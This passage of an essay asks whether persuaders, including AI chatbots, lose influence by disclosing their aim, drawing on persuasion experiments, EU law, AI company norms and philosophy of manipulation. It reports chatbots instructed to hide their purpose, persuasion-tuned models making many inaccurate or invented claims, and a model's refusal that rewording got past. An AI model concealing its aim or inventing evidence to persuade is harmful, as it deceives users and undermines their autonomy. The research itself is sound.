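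The longer card revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, whereas Frank's assistant has volunteered its own. The card also described an aim that didn't depend on whether people were right. It said the chatbot was trying to get them to support the policy "or support it even more if you already agree", so a reader could conclude that no answer would satisfy it. Frank's assistant is trying to change his mind because it has evidence that he is mistaken, and it would have no reason to press him if he had said that the jab gave him a sore arm. If he produced good evidence of his own, it could concede the point.

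Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about the card and was instructed not to reveal its own purpose, so people couldn't usefully discuss the card with it. Frank, however, can ask his assistant why it cares about his vaccination, and it can answer.

The researchers also presented their conversation as outreach from a campaign, whereas Frank opened the chat himself to get help with a note. That may make him trust the assistant more, or he may resent it for arguing with him when he asked for something else. A banner reminded the experiment's participants of the chatbot's aim throughout the chat, while the assistant mentions its aim once.

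Most of these differences suggest that an assistant would lose less by announcing its aim than the campaign's chatbot did. But whoever writes the assistant's instructions can also write the disclosure, and can leave things out. A supplement company could have its assistant say that it wants to correct a health myth without mentioning that it also wants to sell vitamins. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that any disclosure of purpose depends on what the deployer reports, and they argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit. A company might also add the announcement only because being frank helps it sell. Likeable speakers have sometimes been more persuasive when they stated their aim, and an assistant that has been helpful for months may be likeable enough to benefit in the same way.

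### Which styles work for a chatbot?

What an assistant would lose by announcing its aim probably depends on how it persuades. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest comparison of persuasion styles so far. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 British political issues. In most of the conversations, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions about style. Chatbots given the simplest instruction, "be as persuasive as you can", moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a control group.

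The next table compares the other styles with that basic instruction. The last column gives the average number of checkable factual claims the chatbot made per conversation in the third experiment, which used the most recent models.

| Style | Persuasion compared with the basic instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Free choice from all the styles | +1.4 | 12.4 |
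| Debating | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Showing that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Appealing to the person's moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Deep canvassing came last but still moved opinions by nearly 7 points. In the third experiment, it did 3.5 points worse than the basic instruction, but people wrote more messages to the deep-canvassing chatbot than to the fact-based one (about 7 versus 6). Good listening didn't make human canvassers more persuasive either.

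The chatbot's version of deep canvassing also differs from Dana's. Its instructions were to ask open-ended questions, repeat the person's views back to them, and only then offer evidence or anecdotes. Unlike Dana, who could talk about a brother who had slept in his car, the chatbot had no personal story to tell, and such stories seem to account for much of the effect in the doorstep trials. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these methods may work less well for an AI than for a human, perhaps because people find AI less empathic.

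The storytelling chatbot's instructions were to describe "someone you spoke to recently ONLINE not in person", but the set-up didn't supply such a person, so it presumably made people up. An assistant that hid this to avoid ruining the story would be deceiving the listener about more than its aim. An honest assistant could instead retell a documented case and cite its source.

Across the styles, each additional factual claim was associated with a 0.3-point gain in persuasion. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, and a chatbot told to lead with its strongest evidence may persuade people for reasons other than quantity. In the third experiment, the chatbot that emphasised other people's agreement made nearly three times as many claims as the one with the basic instruction but was 0.9 points less persuasive, so the kind of fact probably matters too.

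Models also respond differently to the same instructions. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 14.7 points when told to use facts and evidence and by 11.0 with other instructions. An older version of GPT-4o moved them by 9.9 and 8.2 points respectively. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models outperformed standard campaign adverts, again with differences between models. A style that failed for the models of early 2025 may therefore work better for a later one, and how much disclosure weakens persuasion could also vary between models.

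### The debunking dialogues

Frank's exchange resembles experiments on conspiracy theories more closely than those on policies, because the assistant disputes a factual belief that Frank has just explained. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand started this line of research with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 Turbo to persuade participants out of the theory, and it answered their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and most of that change remained two months later.

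Costello and colleagues compared these conversations with chats about unrelated subjects, which shows that the debunking worked but not whether announcing the chatbot's aim would have weakened it. The later experiments by Boissin and colleagues and by Ballot and colleagues tested identity disclosure, but neither compared a chatbot that announced its aim with one that didn't.

Many believers could probably guess the aim without being told. If someone writes that the Moon landings were fake because the flag moved, and the chatbot immediately explains why a flag would move in a vacuum, the believer can tell which side it is on. Announcing the aim would add little information, but it could still matter by making a believer feel pushed or by showing that the chatbot is open about its aim.

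The setting also gives some reason for optimism about Frank's assistant. Believers stated their own evidence, and they could judge the chatbot's reply to it without knowing why the chatbot was replying. The campaign's chatbot, by contrast, chose both the subject and the evidence.

### What would survive the announcement?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford finds the research on AI persuasion reassuring. He thinks Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and a study of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland both show that evidence and argument matter most, which is how people have always persuaded each other. If he is right, an assistant should be able to announce its aim and keep much of its influence, because a fact that a user can check is just as true when the user knows why the assistant mentioned it.

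But people can't check facts as fast as a chatbot can produce them. When instructed to use facts and evidence, the newer version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation. If Frank spent two minutes on each, he would need nearly an hour to check a conversation of about nine minutes. He would have to take most of the claims on trust, and the announcement gives him a reason to trust the assistant less. He would be right to discount evidence that someone had selected for him, as the invented example of Dana's five studies showed.

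He would also be right to worry about accuracy. Only 62% of this chatbot's claims were accurate, so it may have made about ten inaccurate ones in a typical conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, more generally, most of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% of claims in an average conversation.

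The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence whenever that would help, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a chatbot under pressure to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. Stafford compares this to bullshit in the philosophical sense, speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, and expects people to stop trusting chatbots that behave this way.

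An honest assistant may therefore not have to give up much persuasiveness. When the researchers trained some models to imitate successful conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by about 5 percentage points and persuasion stayed about the same. Models given the basic instruction made only between a fifth and two fifths as many claims as those given the fact-based one, depending on the experiment, but had 79% of the persuasive effect (8.3 ÷ 10.6). An assistant that gave Frank four good claims with a source for each might persuade him nearly as well as one that gave him twenty, and he could check all four before his appointment.

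The chatbots in these comparisons did not disclose their aim. The consent form mentioned only that participants might talk with an AI, and the chatbots had the same instruction to conceal their aim that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later put on their card. We can't assume the ranking of styles would stay the same if the chatbots had stated their aim.

At the end of the session in the first experiment, the researchers told participants that they had been testing whether AI could persuade people, and encouraged anyone whose views had changed to reflect on why. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained, so at least some of the change survived the late disclosure. The disclosure's own effect is unknown, because every participant received it and opinions tend to drift back over a month anyway.

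### What the rules ask for

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system". It makes an exception where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the chatbot is an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, almost everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without a label, so some providers may be able to rely on the exception. The article does not require providers to disclose what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

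Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if two conditions are met. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An assistant that lied to a frail patient to keep him from getting vaccinated might meet all these conditions, but a chatbot that hid its aim while giving mostly accurate facts about tax policy probably would not.

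Announcing an assistant's aim could help a company show that it had followed this rule. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission contrasted manipulation with lawful persuasion, which it described as transparent and respectful of people's autonomy. But announcing the aim wouldn't excuse deception about the facts. If Frank's assistant admitted that it wanted to change his mind and then invented a clinical trial, it would still have deceived him.

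Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, goes further than the AI Act for the messages it covers. Publishers must label political adverts and name the sponsor. If they use personal data to target people, they must also explain the main targeting criteria and the reasons for them. A reader who sees the label "political advertisement" can easily infer an intent to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but they recommend it as a better model for chatbot rules than a bare AI label. It may nonetheless cover a campaign's own chatbot, because its definition of political advertising includes messages spread "by any means".

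In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wrote that if Claude is influencing someone "in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has likely gone wrong". An assistant could meet this standard without ever announcing its aim, as long as it would be comfortable disclosing its influence. Anthropic also wants Claude to state clear evidence plainly, but generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions. Claude could therefore challenge Frank's belief about the flu jab, but should usually stay out of his decision about the shelter.

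In the first version of its Model Spec, a similar document from May 2024, OpenAI instead told assistants not to try to change anyone's mind. In one of its examples, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the recommended reply includes the words "I'm not here to persuade you!" Here the assistant denies any intent to persuade instead of disclosing one. The denial would be false if the assistant kept choosing facts in the hope of changing the user's mind.

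In February 2025, OpenAI replaced this principle with others. Under the new version, an assistant was never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and examples of steering included "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Correcting Frank's mistake arguably doesn't count as the assistant's own agenda, especially if he would want to know he was wrong. But the assistant would still have to mention the evidence on his side, because announcing its aim wouldn't make one-sided evidence balanced.

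Models don't always follow such norms. While preparing their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". It refused in five of ten test runs, in one case replying, "I can't help campaign for a particular tax policy." When they reworded the position to say that some lower-income people "may pay more tax", it argued for the flat tax every time. It also argued for the other 59 policies when instructed to hide its purpose.

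### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out what an assistant would lose by announcing its aim, researchers could recruit people who hold a common factual misconception, such as Frank's belief about the flu jab. Participants would rate their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100, and researchers would then randomly assign them to seven groups. One group would have no conversation. The other six would talk with a chatbot, each group with a different combination of chatbot style (fact-based or rapport-based) and one of three kinds of disclosure.

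The fact-based chatbot would present a few strong pieces of evidence with sources. The rapport-based chatbot would ask people about their experiences, listen, and tell a true story from a documented case. Both would need to meet the same standard of accuracy, or the experiment would partly measure people's reactions to false claims.

The disclosures should differ as little as possible:

| Disclosure | What people see after they have explained their belief |
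|---|---|
| None | The chatbot continues without mentioning its aim, but answers truthfully if someone asks |
| By the chatbot | "I think this is mistaken, and I'd like to change your mind about it." |
| By a third party | A notice from the researchers: "This chatbot will tell you that this is mistaken and try to change your mind about it." |

This chatbot would have no instruction to conceal, so its notice wouldn't reveal one, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card did. If the notice reduced persuasion by much less than half, that would suggest that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants had reacted largely to the secrecy. The researchers could test this directly by adding a group whose chatbot had such an instruction and whose notice revealed it.

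People should be free to end the conversation at any time and still receive payment. The researchers should count everyone who reached the disclosure, including those who left immediately.

Everyone would rate their confidence again after the conversation and a month later, preferably in a survey that didn't mention the chatbot. The researchers could also ask whether people believed particular claims from the conversation. The chatbots would probably make occasional mistakes. Independent fact-checkers could identify these, and the researchers could see whether disclosure made people doubt the false claims more than the true ones. The researchers would have to correct the mistakes for participants after the last survey, or sooner if a mistake might affect someone's health.

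The results could point in several directions.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both disclosures reduce persuasion equally | People respond to the aim, whoever reveals it |
| The chatbot's own disclosure costs less than the notice | People give it credit for honesty, or a notice from researchers sounds more like a warning |
| The fact-based chatbot keeps a larger share of its effect | The questions and stories worked partly because people didn't see their purpose |
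| The rapport-based chatbot keeps a larger share | People discount evidence the chatbot selected, but still trust their own memories |
| Self-disclosure increases persuasion at first but not a month later | Some people agreed to be polite or because they felt pressed |
| Those who stay are just as persuaded, but more people leave | Disclosure costs the chatbot its audience and leaves its arguments as strong as before |
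| People doubt false claims more and true ones no more than before | Disclosure improves people's judgement |

More than one of these could happen at once. If the fact-based chatbot lost half its effect because people stopped believing its false claims, the company that ran it might be disappointed, but its users would be better off.

The number of people needed depends on how much of the effect lasts. Suppose the rapport-based chatbot moved confidence by 7 points, roughly what the deep-canvassing chatbots achieved on policies, and disclosure halved that. Judging by the precision of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's estimates, about 500 people per group would be enough to detect the loss straight after the conversation. If only 40% of each effect remained a month later, more than 3,000 people per group would have to complete the final survey, or over 21,000 in all. That is a large experiment, but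 Hackenburg and colleagues recruited about 42,000 different people for theirs.

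## If a method works only while its aim is hidden, does it disrespect autonomy?

Suppose a trial found that Dana's conversation changes minds only when she keeps her aim to herself. Her campaign might tell her to say nothing. A critic might tell her to stop, because she is failing to respect Frank's autonomy, his capacity to make up his own mind for his own reasons. The critic could argue in four steps:

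1. The method fails once Frank knows its aim.
2. So if he knew the aim, he would not let the method work.
3. So by using it, Dana relies on his having no chance to accept or refuse it.
4. To rely on that is to disrespect his autonomy.

This argument supports the proposal that an influence is suspect if it would fail, or could not be used, once the person knew of it. One could call this the disclosure test. Anthropic has a similar rule about influence that Claude "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing".

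### Kant, Korsgaard and hidden influence

In 1795, Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its guiding principle is incompatible with publicity. He was thinking mainly of rulers and states. For example, a state might promise to help an ally but plan to break the promise whenever that suits it. If it announced this plan, nobody would rely on its promises. Kant reasoned that when announcing a principle would set everyone against it, this must be because it threatens everyone with injustice.

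Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, applies a related idea of Kant's to dealings between two people. Kant objected to false promises because the person who receives one "cannot possibly assent" to it. Korsgaard stresses that the word is "cannot", not "would not". If a thief takes a vase you had meant to give him, you may not mind, but he has still given you no say. She argues that you can assent only if you know what is going on and have some power over it.

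Korsgaard's example is a man who asks you for money and falsely promises to repay it next week. You know he is lying, but you want him to have the money, so you hand it over. Because you don't believe his promise, you haven't accepted it. You have given him a present, or pretended to accept. Korsgaard concludes that an action treats people as mere means if, once they knew about it and had the power to stop it, that action could no longer be what was really happening. A liar treats another person's reason as a tool, working out what to say to get the result he wants.

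Dana passes this test if she is trying to change Frank's mind by asking who has helped him, because he can know this and still let her try. But if she does it while posing as a neutral pollster, he can't knowingly go along with it, because once he knows her aim he no longer takes her for one.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as covertly influencing other people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, such as a tendency to give in when they feel guilty. Victims may lose money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy. Someone under a hidden influence can't take it into account when deciding, as they could with an open threat.

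### Telling the public or telling Frank

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) distinguishes between announcing a general policy of influencing people and disclosing each use of it. A nudge is a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. For example, a school might put fruit first in its cafeteria line because students tend to take what they reach first. Bovens thinks such methods usually "work better in the dark".

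A school that announces that it arranges food to improve diets provides what Bovens calls type interference transparency. Token interference transparency requires that students at the counter be able to recognise that someone has arranged this particular food to influence them.

Bovens argues that announcing the policy is not enough. If a government announced that it would insert subliminal images into television programmes to promote healthy eating, viewers would know the policy but couldn't detect any particular image, because each would appear too briefly to notice. They could only hope that the government wouldn't add adverts for itself before an election. But a sign explaining each cafeteria display might stop it from working. Bovens therefore suggests that it may be enough if a watchful person could in principle notice each use, work out its purpose and protest if the government went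 too far.

SAVE, the Miami canvassing organisation, discloses its general policy when it describes its work online, while Dana discloses a particular use when she tells Frank that she hopes to change his mind. Under Bovens's compromise, she might not have to tell him, as long as he could find out. He can't inspect her intentions as he could a cafeteria counter, but he can ask about them, so the compromise seems to require her to answer honestly. A chatbot instructed to conceal its purpose, like the one in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, would not meet that requirement.

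Even with an honest canvasser, the compromise protects Frank less than it protects a student. One watchful student can expose the cafeteria's methods to the whole school, but nobody else hears the canvasser's conversation with Frank. Frank may also be too absorbed in the conversation to think of asking.

### Does the method fail once people know?

The critic's argument starts with a prediction, which could be wrong. Bovens expected nudges to become less effective if people learned about them while being nudged, but two later experiments suggest that at least some keep their effect. Both tested defaults, options that apply unless people choose something else.

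George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers preselected some of the answers. They told some people about these defaults before they chose and others afterwards, and let them revise their decisions. The defaults influenced people's decisions despite the disclosure.

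In a laboratory experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used a default to increase contributions to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the effect of the default. The researchers also found no evidence that people prone to reactance responded differently to the disclosures.

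These experiments don't show that nudges in general still work when disclosed. The medical decisions were hypothetical, and a drop in effectiveness that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Defaults may also be unusually robust to disclosure. People may keep a default to save effort, and knowing its purpose doesn't make it easier to change.

They may also treat the default as advice. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's suggestion that many nudges are implicit recommendations. An employer who automatically enrols new staff in a pension scheme gives them some evidence that joining is sensible, provided they have reason to think the employer isn't exploiting them. They still have that evidence if the employer explains why the default is there. McKenna doubts that this explains every nudge, since a picture of a fly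 in a urinal improves men's aim but is hard to see as a recommendation.

A method may also keep only part of its effect, as the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did. Suppose Dana has her usual conversation with 100 opponents of the shelter, and 20 come round because of it. Among 100 similar people who hear her state her aim, 10 come round. These figures don't establish that her silence wrongs ten of the 20 and does nothing to the other ten, because disclosure might put off 14 of the 20 and win over four new people who like her frankness (20 − 14 + 4 = 10). Even with a share retained of 1, some people's change of mind could depend on ignorance of her aim, if disclosure put off six people and won over six others.

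Dana doesn't know whom disclosure would put off, so she can't keep quiet only with the others. She has to choose one policy for everyone, and silence wins her ten more supporters in every hundred people than disclosure would. If the technique still partly works after disclosure, she could have won some of her support openly. She still has to justify staying silent to win the rest, and whether she can depends on why disclosure would have put those people off.

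### A smaller effect is not always a refusal

Frank hasn't necessarily refused a method just because it stops working when he learns its aim. He may have corrected a mistake, lost his temper or recognized a trick. If Dana was wrong not to tell him earlier, the reason is different in each case.

Suppose Frank thinks Dana is a neutral surveyor, and she shows him only the study most favourable to her view out of five. If he discounted the study after learning how she had chosen it, he would only be giving it the weight it deserves, not vetoing her method. But if Dana knew he thought she was neutral, she used his mistake to win more agreement than her evidence justified. Announcing her aim might not fix this, because he might still not realise that she had picked the most favourable study.

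Now suppose Frank refuses to look at the council's contract for night staff once he hears that Dana wants to persuade him. Her silence might have helped him judge the shelter on the facts. McKenna makes a similar point about Dan Kahan's work on science communication. Describing climate change to conservatives as an opportunity for business innovation may remove a "block" that kept them from considering the evidence, and McKenna argues that the resulting change of mind can be rational. Kant's reasoning doesn't imply that Dana acted wrongly here either, because Frank's irritation doesn't show that her principle threatens everyone with injustice.

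The critic can reply that Frank is entitled to refuse a conversation even for a poor reason. He may have decided that he doesn't want a campaigner to try to persuade him during dinner, and Dana gets round that decision by letting him think she wants something else. As McKenna argues, showing that someone would be rational to accept an argument doesn't show that it was right to press it on them. So Frank may end up with a well-founded opinion and still have a complaint about how he was led to it. The complaint is minor if he could have ended the visit at any time and can still change his vote. It would be more serious if the decision were irreversible, such as a family's consent to organ donation.

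Finally, suppose Dana never had a brother. Frank's sympathy disappears when he finds out, because it depended on believing a lie. The critic's conclusion is right in this case, since nobody can knowingly accept a false story as true. But the lie would be just as wrong if Frank still felt warmly about the shelter long after learning that nobody had slept in the car.

A drop in persuasion doesn't show whether people had a chance to accept or refuse the conversation in which Dana didn't state her aim. Korsgaard's distinction between "cannot" and "would not" makes that question important. Answering it requires knowing what Dana had led them to believe, whether she would have answered a direct question honestly, and how easily they could have left.

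### Surprises and staged puzzles

Some aims have to stay hidden and yet seem harmless. Frank's friends tell him they are all busy on his birthday, then throw him a surprise party. Their plan would have failed if he had known about it, but few people would accuse them of disrespecting his autonomy.

Teachers hide their aims too. Suppose a mathematics teacher writes this on the board and asks her class whether they accept each line:

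a = b

a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

a + b = b

2b = b

2 = 1

The mistake is in the step from the fourth line to the fifth, where the teacher divides both sides by a − b, which is zero because a equals b. If she had told the students she was going to trick them into overlooking a division by zero, they would have looked for it and wouldn't have learned how easily they could miss it.

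The best reply is that the students and Frank did have an earlier chance to accept or refuse, in more general terms. The students know that teachers set puzzles, and Frank may have told his friends that he loves surprises. Bovens sees little to object to when people choose a "nudging partner", such as a husband who arranges the fridge so that his wife reaches the carrots first. The hidden aim also comes out in both cases, because Frank will see the cake and the teacher will point out the mistake.

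These examples don't excuse Dana, because Frank didn't choose her to influence him, and she may leave without telling him what she was trying to do. But they show that the third step needs a qualification, since people can accept a kind of influence in advance without knowing about each use.

Even if Frank is glad afterwards that Dana changed his mind, his approval is a weaker defence of her than of the friends who planned the party. He liked parties before they planned this one, whereas Dana may have produced the opinion that makes him glad. Someone who now supports the shelter will naturally be pleased that he no longer opposes it. His approval would be better evidence if it rested on something she hadn't changed.

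Bovens is less worried about nudges that bring people's choices into line with what they want overall, and he asks whether the new preference lasts after the nudging stops. If Frank has always believed that neighbours should help each other, supporting the shelter may fit his values better than opposing it did. Bovens worries more when a nudge benefits society but leaves the person worse off. Frank, who lives near the site, could reasonably ask whether that applies to him.

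Explaining a method can also weaken it just by distracting people. McKenna imagines a film about factory farming that shows the animals' conditions with very little narration. The film gives viewers reasons to object to factory farming, but a narrator who kept stating those reasons would draw attention away from the pictures. The film works even though viewers can easily tell that it is meant to change their minds. If Dana interrupted her story to explain why stories move people, Frank might also respond less, even if she had never relied on his ignorance of her aim. A fair disclosure test would tell him the aim without disrupting the conversation.

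Another challenge to the third step comes from De Marco and Douglas's *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, which argues that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. A shopper who sticks to her list will walk past the chocolate at the till even if she doesn't know that the manager put it there to tempt her. Similarly, Frank can stay at three without knowing what Dana hoped for.

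The critic can answer by distinguishing Dana's goal from her method. Frank can decline to support the shelter even if he doesn't know her aim, but he can't decide whether to take part in an attempt to change his mind if he thinks it is a survey. Korsgaard requires that people have knowledge as well as power, and people who can easily resist a hidden influence have only the power.

### Does relying on ignorance damage autonomy?

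In a 2005 article, the philosopher Sarah Buss questioned whether manipulation and deception always undermine autonomy. She argued that people who have been deceived can still weigh their reasons and decide for themselves. Their information is worse than they think, but that is true of most decisions. If Frank leaves his umbrella at home because he doesn't know it will rain, he still makes his own choice. It is not obvious why he would govern himself any less if he didn't know Dana's aim.

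Buss also discussed seduction, in which people may arrange "chance" meetings, hide how keen they are and show only their best sides. Many people would be sorry if courtship had none of this, so respect for autonomy doesn't obviously rule it out.

One reply is that Dana, unlike the rain, plans around Frank's ignorance. He may keep his capacity to decide for himself, but she has arranged what he knows so that he will decide in her favour. Someone can disrespect a capacity without damaging it, just as they can disrespect a person's privacy by trying to read a diary that turns out to be locked. Similarly, in Korsgaard's example of the false promise, you saw through the man's lie and were free to keep your money, but he still tried to get it by deceiving you.

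This reply saves the fourth step but makes it harder to support with experiments. If the disrespect lies in Dana's plan, she can disrespect people she fails to persuade, and she may do nothing wrong to someone who changes his mind without happening to know her aim. How much she changes people's minds, with or without disclosure, is then only indirect evidence of disrespect. It would be more relevant to know whether she would have answered honestly if Frank had asked about her aim.

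Buss's argument also does not make hidden persuasion acceptable. Someone can wrong a person without undermining his autonomy, for instance by breaking a promise to him. If Frank feels used when he learns what Dana was doing, he may be right, even if he made his own decision.

### Can manipulation be open?

Suppose Frank's sister also wants the shelter. She tells him, "I looked after your children all through the divorce, and now you won't do this one thing for me?" Frank gives in, even though he knows exactly what she wants and how she is trying to get it. He also knows that his debt to her has nothing to do with whether the city needs a shelter.

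Many people would say that Frank's sister manipulated him, but if manipulation has to be hidden, she didn't. Someone who thinks it does have to be hidden can reply that if Frank couldn't resist the guilt, she coerced him. If he could resist but gave in, he knowingly acted on a bad reason, and the decision was his own.

Neither description fits very well. Few people would call a remark like hers coercion, and Frank's responsibility for giving in doesn't excuse her for choosing to press on his guilt. A defender might say instead that something was hidden, because Frank didn't realise how strongly guilt affected his judgement. But people rarely know exactly how much an influence affects them. Frank can't tell how much Dana's sincere warmth affects him either, so by this standard almost all persuasion would count as manipulation.

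Other philosophers therefore define manipulation without requiring it to be hidden. Robert Noggle's early work describes it as pushing people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. He later described manipulation as working through trickery or through pressure that falls short of coercion. Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are careless, in that they choose a method because it will work and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons.

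The table applies the three definitions to some examples.

| Example | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Trickery or pressure (Noggle) | Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana states her aim and tells a true, relevant story | No | No, if the sympathy it arouses is fitting | No, if she tells it to show Frank something that matters |
| Frank's sister openly makes him feel guilty | No | Yes | Yes, if she would have said whatever worked |
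| A salesperson flatters a customer, who sees through it but still warms to him | Mostly no | Yes | Yes |
| The mathematics teacher presents her false proof | Yes, until she reveals the mistake | Yes, briefly | No, because she uses it to teach the students to check their reasons |

Klenk's definition best explains the case of the teacher, and campaigners can use it to judge their own methods. When the canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's immigration trial chose between two questions about compassion, they considered which one better helped voters understand immigrants' lives. If they had kept whichever question won the most votes, without caring what voters learned from it, they would have come closer to manipulation, even if they had disclosed everything.

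However, carelessness can't be the only thing that makes hidden influence wrong. Dana might care a great deal about showing Frank good reasons and still pretend to be a pollster so that he will listen. By Klenk's definition she may not be manipulating him, but she would still be deceiving him.

### What people think is hidden

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the United Kingdom to rate 40 influence techniques. Participants imagined someone using each technique to get them to do something that would benefit the speaker, such as handing over money or stealing from an employer. They rated the technique on a scale from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion), and also rated how well hidden the speaker's intentions would be and how harmful the technique was. The table shows some of the average ratings.

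| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Hidden intentions (1 to 7) | Harm (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 5.06 | 2.11 |
| Using humour | 2.81 | 4.75 | 2.22 |
| Revealing something personal | 3.34 | 4.59 | 2.75 |
| Telling a story | 2.88 | 4.23 | 2.55 |
| Flattery, praise or compliments | 3.64 | 4.13 | 2.39 |
| Presenting information or evidence | 2.24 | 3.58 | 2.36 |
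| Making someone feel guilty | 4.49 | 3.13 | 4.56 |
| Making threats | 6.60 | 1.71 | 6.17 |

People thought that friendliness hid a speaker's intentions better than guilt-tripping did, though they considered guilt-tripping closer to manipulation. Muir and colleagues sorted the ratings into two groups, which they called persuasion and manipulative-coercion. Hiddenness averaged 4.12 in the persuasion group and 2.53 in the manipulative-coercion group, although they had predicted the opposite.

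This contrast is partly due to threats and similar techniques, which people find both coercive and obvious. Across the published averages for all 40 techniques, a technique's position on the scale has a correlation of about −0.6 with how hidden the persuader's intentions are. Without threats, intimidation and forcefulness, the correlation weakens to about −0.4. Muir and colleagues report a correlation close to zero, but they seem to have compared participants' overall ratings rather than techniques.

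The survey supports Klenk and Noggle's view that manipulation can be open, but doesn't prove it. Participants already knew that the imaginary speaker wanted something from them, so they may have struggled to judge what they would have missed in real life. An average near 4 can mean that people agreed a technique was manipulative, or that some called it persuasion and others coercion. People can also use a word in a way that overlooks a morally important difference.

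The results are more informative about how people might react to Dana. Her main tools are friendliness, personal disclosure and stories, which participants rated as relatively hidden but not very harmful. Participants may not mind a hidden intention when the technique is gentle, or they may underestimate the danger, as Muir and colleagues fear. A romance scammer, for example, starts with friendliness and confidences and asks for money later.

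### What the test can establish

Failing the disclosure test is a warning sign, not proof of disrespect. It shows that the method works partly because people don't know something, so the persuader has to justify using it. Dana might be able to do so if irritation would have kept Frank from looking at sound evidence, or if he had agreed beforehand to this kind of influence. She has no good justification if she caused his mistake, or knowingly took advantage of it, to win agreement that her evidence didn't support.

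So it helps to ask whether Frank would respond differently if he knew Dana's aim, and also whether a fair-minded person in his place would have a good reason to. If a fair-minded person would have a good reason, and Dana keeps quiet because of it, the case against her is strong, even if Frank himself wouldn't have cared.

We can also ask whether persuaders would be willing to disclose a method, regardless of whether it would still work once disclosed. The teacher could happily defend her puzzle to parents, although it wouldn't work on students who knew about it. Frank's sister might be ashamed to repeat her remark in front of friends, even though it works on Frank when he knows what she is doing. Defenders of nudging have borrowed a similar test from the philosopher John Rawls, the publicity principle, under which a government shouldn't use methods that it would be unable or unwilling to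 defend in public. Hansen and Jespersen argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that meeting this condition doesn't necessarily make a nudge acceptable.

Kant recognised a similar limit. He warned that being able to announce a principle doesn't make it just, since a ruler with enough power has no need to hide his plans. Korsgaard gives an example of deception that passes Kant's test. Suppose a murderer comes to your door, pretending to be an ordinary visitor, and asks whether your friend is at home. You could announce to the world that you always lie to murderers and still fool this one, because he thinks you don't know what he is. Korsgaard thinks this lie may be permissible because of the murderer's evil purpose, not because you could announce your policy. He has no more chance to assent to the lie than any other victim of deception.

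Persuaders can also disrespect people without hiding anything. McKenna takes an example from the philosopher George Tsai, in which a father bombards his daughter with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. She knows what he wants, and his arguments may be good. But they make it harder for her to think about the choice herself, because there are so many of them and they come from her father at the wrong moment.

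McKenna also describes a patient, Craig, whose doctor keeps urging him to use a device for his chronic condition. The doctor knows the device's medical benefits but not what living with it would be like, and he also controls which treatments Craig can get. Craig needs time to consider how the device would fit into his life, and disclosing the doctor's aim would not give him that time. Dana has less power over Frank than a doctor or a father would, but she too could tell him exactly what she wanted and then keep talking after he had asked her to leave.
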